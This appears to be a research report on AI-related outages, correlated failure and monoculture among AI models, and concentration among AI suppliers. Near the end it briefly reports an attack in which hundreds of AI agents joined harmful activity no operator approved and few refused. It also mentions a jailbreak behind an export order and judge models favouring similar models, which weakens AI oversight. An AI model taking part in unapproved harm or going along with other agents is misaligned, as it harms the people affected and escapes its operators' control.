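Microsoft also said that its outage did not stem from "AI / agents". That rules out an AI agent as the immediate cause, but AI could still have had an earlier role, because the company didn't explain what the network fix was for. If the fix closed a security hole that an AI tool had found, the chain would resemble Clayton's account of the NSA, but there is no evidence that it did. The PHP patches are very unlikely to have been involved, since they appeared in October and Microsoft began installing its fix in the summer.

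The air traffic failure did by far the most damage of the five and has the most detailed explanation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the country for more than four hours. The disruption lasted three days and affected more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026). L3Harris (2026), the contractor that maintains the network, reported on November 30 that two types of router were incompatible, that a recent change of one line from copper to fibre had made this worse, and that a flood of messages had then overwhelmed the network. The trouble spread to 17 of the FAA's 22 en route traffic centres, as Hanson (2026) reports in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*.

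Other parties dispute parts of this. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the router maker Juniper, said that its device had performed "exactly as it was configured and did not fail", according to Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*. On December 1 the FAA still said publicly that the root cause was under investigation. But the dispute is over routers and who configured them, and neither company has blamed AI or the PHP patches. The FAA's network has failed in a similar way before. In 2009, Hanson recalls, a technician from the same contractor's predecessor misconfigured a router, causing an outage that delayed 820 flights.

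First explanations can change quickly. On the night of the ground stop, *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (CBS News, 2026) cited sources who said a network update had caused a reboot and a crash. Seventeen days later, the contractor gave a different and more complicated explanation. Clayton's explanation of the NSA outage dates from the day it happened, which is a reason to treat it as tentative.

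Many people looked for one explanation of the whole week. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, called the timing "too coincidental" and asked for a team of intelligence professionals to challenge the official view. But coincidences are easy to find when people look for them. Other events from the Friday of the ground stop, listed in PBS News' *Could everything be broken?* (2026), can be explained without a common cause: a tanker hit a cruise ship in New Orleans and overturned it, suspicious drones flew over a US air base in Britain, and somebody found a bomb near an ethanol plant in Ohio.

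How surprising a week like this is depends heavily on which outages count as big, and people usually decide that after a cluster has caught their attention. Suppose that outages big enough for the national news happen independently of one another. If there are 25 a year, the chance that at least five fall within some seven-day period during the year is about 3 percent. If there are 50, it is about 40 percent. News reports added the hotel company Marriott to the list after it had trouble with sign-ins on November 17, but in a quieter week they might not have covered the problem at all.

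Clayton told a House committee that the cluster consisted of "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes". He had also blamed a general wave of patching and upgrades, and Senator Mark Warner attributed the pressure to patch to AI, which finds vulnerabilities "at unprecedented speed". Although these claims seem to conflict, both could be true. Perhaps no outage caused another and no attacker caused them all, but the pressure to patch made each one more likely.

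To show that, somebody would have to check the organisations' records and find that each was making a change for the same reason, and would not otherwise have made it. The NSA's is the only case so far in which an official has named a specific set of patches. *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that cybersecurity experts and US officials thought rapid patching was probably a major factor in the disruptions, including those to travel. It was published eleven days before L3Harris reported its findings about the routers.

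### Why 95 percent is the wrong answer

Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to the security firm Qualys. Using the 2026 and 2025 counts as r1 and r0 in the excess fraction, (r1 − r0) / r1, gives about 19/20, or 0.95. Any outage that a Microsoft patch caused that month would then seem to have a 95 percent chance of being due to AI. *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* (Goldstein, 2026) gives a lower figure of nearly 1,100 fixes, but the result is still about 95 percent.

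r1 and r0 should be rates of harm, but these figures are numbers of fixes. Microsoft delivers many of its fixes in monthly bundles, so a company that installed one bundle in November 2025 may well have installed one in November 2026 that contained 20 times as many fixes.

Suppose the smaller bundle had a 1 percent chance of breaking something. If the danger comes from restarting the machines, the larger bundle also has a 1 percent chance, and the excess fraction is zero. If each fix adds its own independent risk, the larger bundle's chance is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent, and the excess fraction is about 0.95. We can't tell from the number of fixes alone which of these is closer to the truth.

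The risk per fix has probably also changed. Yuval Itzchakov of the company A Security told The Straits Times that emergency patches now go into core infrastructure within hours, often without full testing. Goldstein, who used to run Chicago's computer systems, remembers letting patches "bake in" while other organisations found out what they broke, and thinks there is no longer time for this. If haste doubled the average risk per fix, a 20-fold rise in fixes would mean a 40-fold rise in failures, and the fraction would rise to 0.975. But AI tools may find many small flaws that are harmless to fix. If the average risk per fix fell to a tenth of its earlier level, failures would only have doubled, and the fraction would be 0.5.

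The estimate also depends on r0, which should describe November 2026 in a world without AI. November 2025 is a poor substitute because Microsoft's products changed during the year, researchers may have looked harder for flaws for reasons unrelated to AI, and a single month can be unusual. If Microsoft would have made 300 fixes in November 2026 without AI, then AI accounts for 75 percent of the fixes rather than 95 percent. But AI tools were already finding some flaws in 2025, and correcting for that would raise the estimate.

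The outages may also have followed a compound pathway, in which AI added to older problems. John Cosgrove, who advises firms on security and resilience, told The Straits Times that banks and others had used AI to pursue efficiency and cut costs, and had let technical problems build up as a result. He thought this might have been harmless by itself, but that AI now brings more changes than they can keep up with.

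Even a correct figure for Microsoft's patches would not explain the outages that week in November, because none of the five organisations blamed any of those 1,200 patches for its outage.

### What attackers might have done

The excess fraction also assumes that AI prevented no harm, so a fair account of the PHP case has to include what would have happened if defenders had not found the flaws in August.

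OpenAI said that, to its knowledge, "frontier AI found these vulnerabilities before attackers did". If that is right, the benefit could far outweigh three days of trouble with an internal network. The NSA warned that attackers could take control of web servers without a password, then steal data or move deeper into a network.

How much harm AI prevented depends on how soon attackers would have found the flaws themselves. When several teams can find a flaw with current tools, criminals and hostile states with similar tools probably can too. Greig writes that Wiz and another firm, Trail of Bits, also found these flaws in audits. Calif and OpenAI reported the same problem on the same day, which also suggests attackers would have found it soon, though Calif was working in OpenAI's own programme, which weakens this evidence.

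The case against is that the flaws had stayed hidden for more than a decade, and any attacker could locate them by studying the patches. Greig cites an estimate by the security group Cisco Talos that about half of vulnerable PHP systems may never receive a patch. The owners of those systems are worse off if nobody would otherwise have found the flaws for another ten years. Cloudflare, which protects millions of websites, saw early attacks as the news broke, and Goldstein writes that attackers were exploiting the flaws within days.

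Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the patches came out and before the leak of October 20, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). This could support either side. An attacker may have found the flaws independently, in which case the defenders were only just in time. Or the attacker may have learned of them through one of the many organisations preparing the patches, in which case the discovery itself prompted the attempt.

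The case for finding the flaws early is still the stronger one. If a mass attack on the world's websites would have done 100 times as much harm as all the disruption from patching, early discovery was worthwhile as long as it lowered the chance of such an attack by more than one percentage point, which it very probably did. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who now works in venture capital, argues more generally in The Straits Times that AI helps both attackers and defenders but is the more "valuable friend" to defenders, even though large-scale patching sometimes causes problems. Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, is less hopeful. He told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI is not yet as good at repairing flaws as at exploiting them.

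However, the case for finding flaws does not justify installing every patch within hours. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,000 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in 2026, of which attackers were known to have exploited 1,363, or about 1.4 percent. An organisation that could identify those few could patch them at once and test the other patches for a week or two. But nobody knows in advance which flaws attackers will exploit, and some may have gone unexploited because people patched them in time. Waiting has also become riskier, since attackers now use AI to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it repairs, according to a Google report that Grantham-Philips and colleagues describe.

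Sorting patches by danger would not have spared the NSA, because the PHP flaws would have been near the top of any such list. A remedy has to come earlier or later in the chain. An agency can practise restarting its old systems before it has to do so in a hurry. PHP's security team has started changing its procedures to allow majority decisions, which might have got the repair out in 2024.

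## Correlated failure across AI systems

The two PHP flaws caused an emergency in many countries at once because so many websites use PHP. An AI monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on much the same models, could lead to correlated failure in a similar way. People often rely on several barriers to stop a compound pathway, but if one mistake can get through all of them, the barriers protect people much less than they think.

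### What a shared cause does to three checks

Suppose a hospital has three AI systems check every prescription, and each misses 1 percent of dangerous doses. If the misses are independent, all three systems miss 0.01³ of dangerous doses, or one in a million. But suppose 10 percent of each system's misses have a cause that makes all three miss the same dose, such as an error in a reference work they all learned from. All three then miss 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of dangerous doses, or about one in a thousand. That is about 1,000 times the risk with independent misses, even though each system still misses only 1 percent.

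Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several systems fail because of the same weakness. Suppose three AI systems each miss 1 percent of cases, and a shared weakness causes some of those misses. Adding a fourth system with the same weakness wouldn't reduce the risk that all of them miss the same case. Eliminating the misses they don't share wouldn't reduce it either, but halving the misses they do share would halve it. Testing the systems one at a time would not reveal the problem, because it would show that each misses 1 percent of cases but not which misses they share.

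Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a way to measure how much more often every system fails the same person than chance would produce. They divide the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently, which is the product of their failure rates. A score of 1 means that shared failure is no more common than chance would produce. If three employers each wrongly reject 20 percent of good applicants, and do so independently, all three reject 0.8 percent of good applicants. If they use the same software, each employer still rejects 20 percent, but all three reject the same people, so the score is 0.2 / 0.008 = 25.

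Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, looked for such failures in commercial products from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others. They used an audit that ran three competing products on each of eleven datasets between 2020 and 2022. Here are three of the results, with the error rates multiplied together to give the expected figure:

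| Task | Best product's errors | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising spoken digits | 21.7% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Judging the tone of delivery reviews | 11.0% | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| Recognising spoken commands | 1.9% | 0.004% | 1.0% |

In every row, more than half of the best product's errors were on items that the other two also got wrong, compared with 10 percent in the hospital example. The gap between expected and observed shared failures is also widest for the most accurate products, at about fivefold for the digits and about 250-fold for the commands. A buyer of very accurate systems therefore risks the most by assuming independence.

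Improving one product did surprisingly little for the people whom all three products had failed. Items that both competitors also got wrong made up 27 percent of the errors a product could have fixed, but only 10 percent of the errors it did fix.

The causes of correlated failure are less clear. Bommasani and colleagues found that models trained on the same data usually shared more failures than models trained on separate samples of similar data. Their results for models built on a shared base model were mixed. Image classifiers built on one large model, CLIP, shared fewer failures than classifiers trained from scratch on a smaller dataset, perhaps because CLIP was trained on much more varied data. How developers adapted the base model also affected how many failures the models shared. A shared base model is a good reason to check for correlated failure, but it doesn't prove that the failures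 are correlated.

### Ten forecasters worth fewer than two

Correlation also weakens the benefit of averaging many opinions. If N forecasters make errors of the same typical size, and r is the average correlation between two forecasters' errors, the variance of their average is

(variance of one forecaster's error) × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N

With independent errors, it would be the variance of one forecaster's error divided by N. The *effective number*, the number of independent forecasters who would do as well, is therefore

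N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

When r is 0, this is N, and when r is 1, it is 1. As N grows, it approaches 1/r, so with an r of 0.5, even a million forecasters are worth only about two independent ones.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) applied the formula to AI agents in a prediction market. Ten agents, each starting with $100, took turns betting on questions from a test of common misconceptions. Each question had one true answer and one false one, and an agent bet only when its confidence was above the market price. Across four families of small models, copies of the same model had an r of about 0.68, so ten copies were equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent forecasters.

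Adding more copies didn't help. The effective number stayed between 1.41 and 1.48 as the market grew from five agents to 40. A market of ten agents was right 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 70.2 percent for a single agent, a difference within the margin of error. So the market was probably no worse than one agent, but there is no sign that it was better.

The effective number can overstate how much protection barriers give, though. In the hospital example, r is only about 0.1, so the three checks count as 3 / 1.2 = 2.5 independent ones. But the correlation makes all three a thousand times more likely to fail together. One and a half independent checks would give the same probability of joint failure, since 0.01^1.5 = 0.001. The formula is right for averages, but anyone who relies on at least one check working should estimate the probability of joint failure directly.

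### A better tool that leaves everyone worse off

So far, monoculture has done harm through mistakes that many systems share. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, found a subtler problem. Under ordinary conditions, everyone can end up worse off after adopting an algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces and everyone was right to adopt it.

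Suppose two firms each want to hire one person. Two applicants are each worth 100 to either firm, and the rest are worth nothing. A coin toss decides which firm hires first, and each firm hires the highest-ranked applicant still available on its list.

- The algorithm always ranks a strong applicant first, and a quarter of the time it ranks the other one second. Both firms get the same list.
- Each firm's own recruiter ranks a strong applicant first 80 percent of the time and never ranks one second. The two recruiters work independently.

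Either strong applicant is equally likely to come first on a list. If both firms use the algorithm, whichever hires first gets 100 and the other gets 25 on average, so each can expect 62.5. If both use recruiters, the first to hire gets 80 on average. The other firm's recruiter has an 80 percent chance of putting a strong applicant first, and a 60 percent chance that the person is still available, which gives 48. Each firm can then expect 64. The full set of results for one firm is:

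| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 64 | 60 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 85 | 62.5 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it, and both drop from 64 to 62.5. Two recruiters make more mistakes than the algorithm, but they sometimes find different strong candidates.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate hiring algorithm that two firms will both adopt, even though it leaves both worse off than if neither had used it. The first condition is that when independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. The second is that a firm that hires second does better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. They compare the result to Braess's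 paradox, in which a new road makes every driver's journey longer.

The losses in their examples are small. With three firms and four candidates, each firm's expected value fell from about 0.552 to 0.551, and in another case the total fell by about 4 percent. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. If the algorithm is accurate enough, sharing it is an improvement.

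Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) have since shown in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that the loss is limited. For any number of firms and sources of advice, the best possible total is at most twice what the firms get when each chooses for itself. The main assumption is that a ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one.

The proof compares the firms' actual choices with the best possible ones. Under the best choices, some firms would hire people whom earlier firms actually hire. If those people account for at least half of the best total value, the firms already get at least half of it. Otherwise, more than half of that value comes from people who are still available to the firms that would hire them under the best choices. Each of these firms could get its share by switching methods, and since no firm gains by switching, together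 they must already get at least that much.

This result is reassuring about hiring but has little bearing on disasters, because the proof assumes that no candidate is worth less than zero. Kleinberg and Raghavan had shown that when a bad hire can cost a firm money, a shared algorithm can turn a positive total into a negative one. Likewise, a bad decision about a power grid can do more damage than no decision.

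### Do different companies' models make the same mistakes?

An organisation worried about monoculture might buy models from several companies. Whether this works depends on how alike the models are. Most of the evidence on this comes from multiple-choice tests, where it is easy to see whether two models gave the same wrong answer.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 349 models on about 12,000 questions and 71 models on about 14,000. In the larger group, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 12.7 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the smaller group, whose questions had fewer options, the rates were 60 percent and 33 percent. Models were more likely to make the same errors if they shared a company or architecture, or if both were accurate, even when they came from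 different companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. They corrected for the fact that good models agree a lot anyway. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on 81 percent of questions and both wrong on 1 percent. Their measure is

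(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It counts two different wrong answers as disagreement, and it takes account of how much probability each model gave to each answer.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models mark the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Part of this correlation arose because similar models were also more accurate, but after controlling for accuracy it was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge. Qwen2.5-72B gave a smaller model from its own family 71 percent and a Llama model 67 percent, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, by 51 percent to 41. Companies increasingly use one model to check another, and these checks are weakest against errors that both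 models make.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 forecasting questions about real events to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The questions came from Metaculus, and their answers were already known. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. With an average correlation of 0.77, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, from 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77). (Spiro gives 1.3.) Leaving out the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference.

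But much of this correlation may come from the way Spiro measures errors, as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Every model's error includes the same outcome, so even random guesses would have correlated errors. Suppose two people chose probabilities at random, independently of each other and of events, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. If half the events happened, the outcome would add a shared variance of 0.25 to their errors, and each person's guesses would add a separate variance of 0.0625. The correlation would be 0.25 / 0.3125 = 0.8, about as high as for the three models, although the two people have no bias in common. Better evidence of a shared bias is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

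These three studies used models that are now well behind the best. If mistakes converge as models improve, today's models may make more similar mistakes than those models did, but that is an extrapolation.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to predict which models will fail together without first giving them a test. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the answers in pairs, much as one would zip a file. Two answers that compress well together share a lot of structure. To remove the effects of length and which characters a model uses, they also compressed shuffled versions of the same answers and subtracted what those predicted.

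Pairs of models that differed more on this measure gave the same wrong answer less often on ten unrelated tests. The correlation averaged −0.216 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning, and it was negative on all ten tests. This relationship is weak, accounting for about 5 percent of the variation between pairs, but it was still useful. Groups of five models chosen for their diversity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups.

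### How much agreement is too much?

All these studies compare the agreement they observe with what they would expect from unrelated models. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that the expected agreement is partly the researcher's choice. They are well placed to criticise, since Garg worked on the study by Kim and colleagues and Raghavan on the original hiring model.

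The simplest problem is that two unconnected models can seem to fail together too often because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and neither model ever gets them wrong. On the hard half, each model errs 40 percent of the time, independently of the other. Each has an overall error rate of 20 percent, so a researcher who ignores difficulty expects both to be wrong on 4 percent of questions. In fact both are wrong on 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 8 percent, twice the expected rate.

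Jo and colleagues reanalysed the kind of data that Kim and colleagues had used, adjusting for how difficult each question was and how attractive each wrong answer was. Most estimates of excess agreement shrank a great deal, and some became slightly negative.

Researchers can't easily rule out a monoculture, because they have to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own results. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions in it look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed almost unrelated, and the correlation appeared only as they added models from other companies. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty and ability can explain away any pattern of agreement. In the more varied collection of models, from the platform Hugging Face, some of the pattern remained, and the models fell into two clusters that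 matched their developers more closely than their abilities. For the other, less varied collection, Jo and colleagues couldn't decide between the two explanations.

The objection most weakens claims that AI models in general agree "too much", but it also weakens the finding that better models make more similar mistakes. As models improve, more of their remaining errors are on trick questions and questions with a wrong answer key, where any good test-taker might choose the same option and be marked wrong.

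Comparisons between groups of models on the same questions are more reliable, because difficulty can't easily explain why models from one company share more errors than models from different companies. The best evidence of this kind is an experiment by Begin and colleagues, who compared versions of Tulu 3 before and after *preference optimisation*, the stage of training that pushes a model towards answers people prefer. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 for a larger one. Tieman and Markou's result also looks fairly reliable, because they estimated how often other models' wrong answers coincide on each question, and because hard questions affect similar and dissimilar pairs alike.

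Raw rates of joint failure are useful too, if they are not overinterpreted. If three speech products all fail to understand a caller, the caller is stuck, whether the reason is a shared flaw or a bad telephone line. A hospital that wants to know how often its three checks will fail together can ignore the dispute about baselines. The dispute matters when someone asks whether AI is to blame, because that requires comparing AI with whatever would have been used instead. Human experts also make the same mistakes as one another. Toups and colleagues found that dermatologists were more uniform than AI models in which skin images they got right and wrong, although only the models became more uniform on darker skin.

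### From shared errors to shared harm

Models that make the same mistakes can cause harm at the same time, though they don't necessarily do so. When they do, the harm is concentrated in rare, large events. Suppose 100 hospitals use dosing software, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of an error that kills one patient. The expected number of deaths is one a year whether or not the errors are correlated. If they are independent, the chance of ten or more deaths in a year is less than one in ten million. If they are perfectly correlated, there is a 1 percent chance each year of 100 deaths.

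For that to happen, the hospitals have to encounter the dangerous case at about the same time. If the software is wrong about one rare combination of drugs, and patients who take it turn up months apart, the hospital where the first one dies can warn the other 99. But a new epidemic could bring such patients to all 100 hospitals in the same week.

The stakes also have to be similar. The same misjudgement can kill a patient in intensive care, leave one who is about to go home unharmed, and even benefit some people. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When the firms used 20 different language models to rank applicants, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3 percent if the firms had chosen at random. But in a second simulation, where each firm had one post to fill, applicants who found work got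 jobs they liked better when all the firms used the same model. The favoured applicants had many offers to choose from, and the firms they turned down hired someone else. Shared errors still hurt the firms, which missed more of the best people.

Finally, there must be no independent check. A pharmacist who works out doses by hand would catch most of the software's errors, but one who has come to trust the software might not. Spiro looked for this influence among the human forecasters on Metaculus, using 179 questions that were open before and after the launch of ChatGPT. The forecasters did move in the models' direction, but almost all of this movement was explained by both being drawn towards the truth. The remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

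This is weak evidence that people resist the models' biases, because the study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and their combined forecasts were much more accurate than any of the three models'. People with less expertise have less reason to overrule a model. The forecasters may also have already shared the models' biases. Before ChatGPT, people and models overestimated similar kinds of events, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. Five topics are too few to prove much, but if models learned their biases from people, people may be poor at catching them.

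Another copy of the same model is likely to be a poor check on an AI system, because both may be disposed to fail in the same way. Tieman and Markou cite the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of AI agents took part in harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused. The agents may have shared a disposition to take part, but they were also communicating, so they may have persuaded one another too.

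AI systems can jointly cause harm without any of them making an error. In the hypothetical blackout, every home controller did what its owner wanted, so a study of correlated errors would have found none.

### What diversity can fix

A second model is most valuable as a backup. A backup that fails independently of the main system can reduce risk more than an identical copy would, even if it is much less accurate. For example, if the main system misses 1 percent of dangerous doses, adding an identical copy leaves the miss rate at 1 percent, while adding an independent system that misses 5 percent cuts it to 0.05 percent.

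The case for diversity is weaker when each organisation has to rely on a single model. In the job market that Kim and colleagues simulated, firms did best when each used the latest model from one of several companies. Those models were more alike than a random selection, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

Real models are never fully independent, which limits the benefit of combining different ones. Begin and colleagues found a correlation (r) of about 0.40 between models from different families, so ten of them are worth about 2.2 independent forecasters, compared with 1.4 for ten copies of one model. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that figure above 2.5. Giving copies of a single model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered r from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy, and is cheaper than adding another family. These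 figures come from small models on one kind of question, so they are only a rough guide.

Gaps in shared data are harder to fix. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses this for simple classifiers. If a model fails on a case because of random choices made during training, retraining on the same data with fresh random choices can help. For suitably stable training methods, the chance that every version fails shrinks exponentially with the number of versions. But sometimes the data contain nothing about the case. If one patient in 1,000 has a certain condition, a dataset of 1,000 patients has about a 37 percent chance of including none of them. Every model trained on that dataset may then make the same mistake about such patients, however many models there are. The remedy is more data, since with 5,000 patients the chance of including none falls to about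 0.7 percent.

Buying different models also doesn't prevent correlated failures when they all follow the same signal, such as the price of electricity in the invented blackout. Ten models from ten companies will still stop together if they all run in the same data centre and it fails.

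## Dependence on a few AI suppliers

Rival AI companies may share data centres, among other things. An organisation that buys from several of these companies can therefore depend on the same supplier through more than one of them without knowing it.

### The layers under an AI service

An AI service rests on five layers:

1. Chips. Large models need specialised processors. Nvidia is the leading designer, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures chips for Nvidia and for most of its competitors.
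2. Data centres and power. Thousands of these chips run in one building, which needs a steady supply of electricity and cooling.
3. Cloud. Companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computing in their data centres.
4. Base model. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic trains a model and sells access to it, often through a cloud company.
5. Application. Another company builds a product on the model, such as a chatbot that answers a bank's customers.

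Failures in these layers take effect at different speeds. If an earthquake stopped a chip factory, services would keep running on their existing chips, and shortages would build up over months. If a cloud company's data centres failed, the applications running there could stop within seconds.

Suppose a bank buys a customer chatbot from one company, a fraud detector from a second and a coding assistant from a third. Its contracts list three suppliers, but the chatbot and the coding assistant use the same base model, which runs on the same cloud as the fraud detector. The bank also keeps its own records on that cloud. If the cloud failed, all three products would stop, and staff couldn't open the records they would need to do the work by hand.

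The bank may have no way of finding this out. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how people will use them, and that users don't know those weaknesses. Companies in between may add risks when they adapt the model. Suppliers often keep what they know confidential for commercial reasons, and some risks appear only when parts from different suppliers interact.

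British financial firms report knowing less about the AI systems they buy than about those they build. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents a survey that the Bank runs with the Financial Conduct Authority. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that 24 percent of respondents claimed deep knowledge of the systems they buy, compared with 77 percent for systems they build. For the systems they buy, 81 percent relied on the vendor's assurances and contracts. Outside suppliers provided 53 percent of the AI systems that firms rated most important, up from 35 percent in 2024.

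Good figures on concentration exist for only some of the layers, and they measure different things. For data centres, DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) cites the German economist Clemens Fuest's estimate that the United States controls 75 percent of the world's AI infrastructure, China 15 percent and Europe less than 5 percent. These shares are for countries, not companies, but they matter when a government can order a service to stop.

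The best figures on concentration among cloud and base-model suppliers come from British finance. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the three largest providers accounted for 73 percent of the cloud providers that firms reported, 44 percent of the model providers and 33 percent of the data providers. By 2026, three suppliers held 79 percent of the reported relationships for cloud and computing power, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). The rise from 73 to 79 percent is weak evidence that concentration increased, because only about 100 firms completed the whole 2026 survey and the two surveys may have used slightly different categories.

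Firms seem to use a wider variety of models than of clouds, so a firm that changes its model supplier may well stay on the same cloud. The figure for models could be too low, because firms can report only the suppliers they know about. The bank with three contracts, for example, might not name the base model.

### Two suppliers on one cloud

A *single point of failure* is a component whose loss stops everything that depends on it. Whether a supplier is one depends on its *substitutability*, which is how quickly and fully a customer could replace it. A *fallback* is what a customer uses when the main service fails, such as a second model, older software, or staff who do the work by hand.

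Suppose a company uses two AI suppliers, each available 99.9 percent of the time. Each is then down for about 8.8 hours a year. If their outages are independent, both are down at once for one millionth of the time (0.001 × 0.001), or about 32 seconds a year.

Suppose that both suppliers run on the same cloud, and that its failures cause half of each supplier's downtime. The cloud is then down 0.05 percent of the time, so the company loses both suppliers for about 4.4 hours a year. That is 500 times as long as with independent outages, although each supplier is still available 99.9 percent of the time. Even if the cloud caused only 1 percent of each supplier's downtime, the company would lose both for about 11 times as long as it would expect from independent outages.

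Moving one of the suppliers to another cloud would bring the figure back to about 32 seconds, provided the two clouds really fail independently.

Rival AI companies rely on some of the same infrastructure. In November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare cut off many users of both ChatGPT and Claude for several hours. A company that kept one as a fallback for the other could have lost access to both.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

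A supplier can also become unavailable for legal reasons, as the US government showed in June 2026. Anthropic had released two versions of its most powerful model: Fable 5 for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for selected customers. Asia Times notes that they had been out for three days when the company received an export-control order on June 12. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

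Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (The Hacker News, 2026). Kahn reported that night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) that Anthropic's other models still worked, including Opus 4.8, the newest of its less powerful models.

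Officials were worried about a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had turned up only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. The government never published the order, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the Commerce Department most likely used its power to tell a company privately that certain exports need a licence. The department has used that power fairly regularly to restrict sales of chip technology to China, but never this broadly.

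By Sunday, more than 100 executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google had written to the government, saying the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). DW later reported more than 170 signatories. Security teams had been using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities, and Anthropic had opened it to more than 150 organisations earlier that month. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official, warned that a blunt restriction could slow patching and push people towards less transparent workarounds.

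Foreign governments were angrier. Britain asked for an exemption and the United States refused. President Macron said France would not buy models from companies whose service could be cut off overnight.

Customers' statements are better documented than their actions. In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*, Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank said, "You can't rely on something that could be switched off." Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a think tank, expected customers to look for alternatives and thought this gave an advantage to open models, which customers can download and run themselves. These were predictions from the first days of the ban, and nobody has published a count of customers who switched.

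The government relented in stages. In late June it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). On June 30 it lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Anthropic promised to give federal authorities early access to future models for testing. Fable 5 would now hand over some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to Opus 4.8 (RANE, 2026), so customers whose software depended on how Fable 5 handled those tasks did not get back exactly the same product.

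The case is strong evidence that a government can remove a leading AI model worldwide within hours, without warning or public reasons, but weak evidence about how much damage this does. Hardly anyone could have rebuilt a business around Fable 5 in three days, and customers who went back to Opus 4.8 were no worse off than the week before. Some security teams probably lost more because they had used Mythos for longer in a limited preview, but they could still use other models, and the interruption lasted 19 days.

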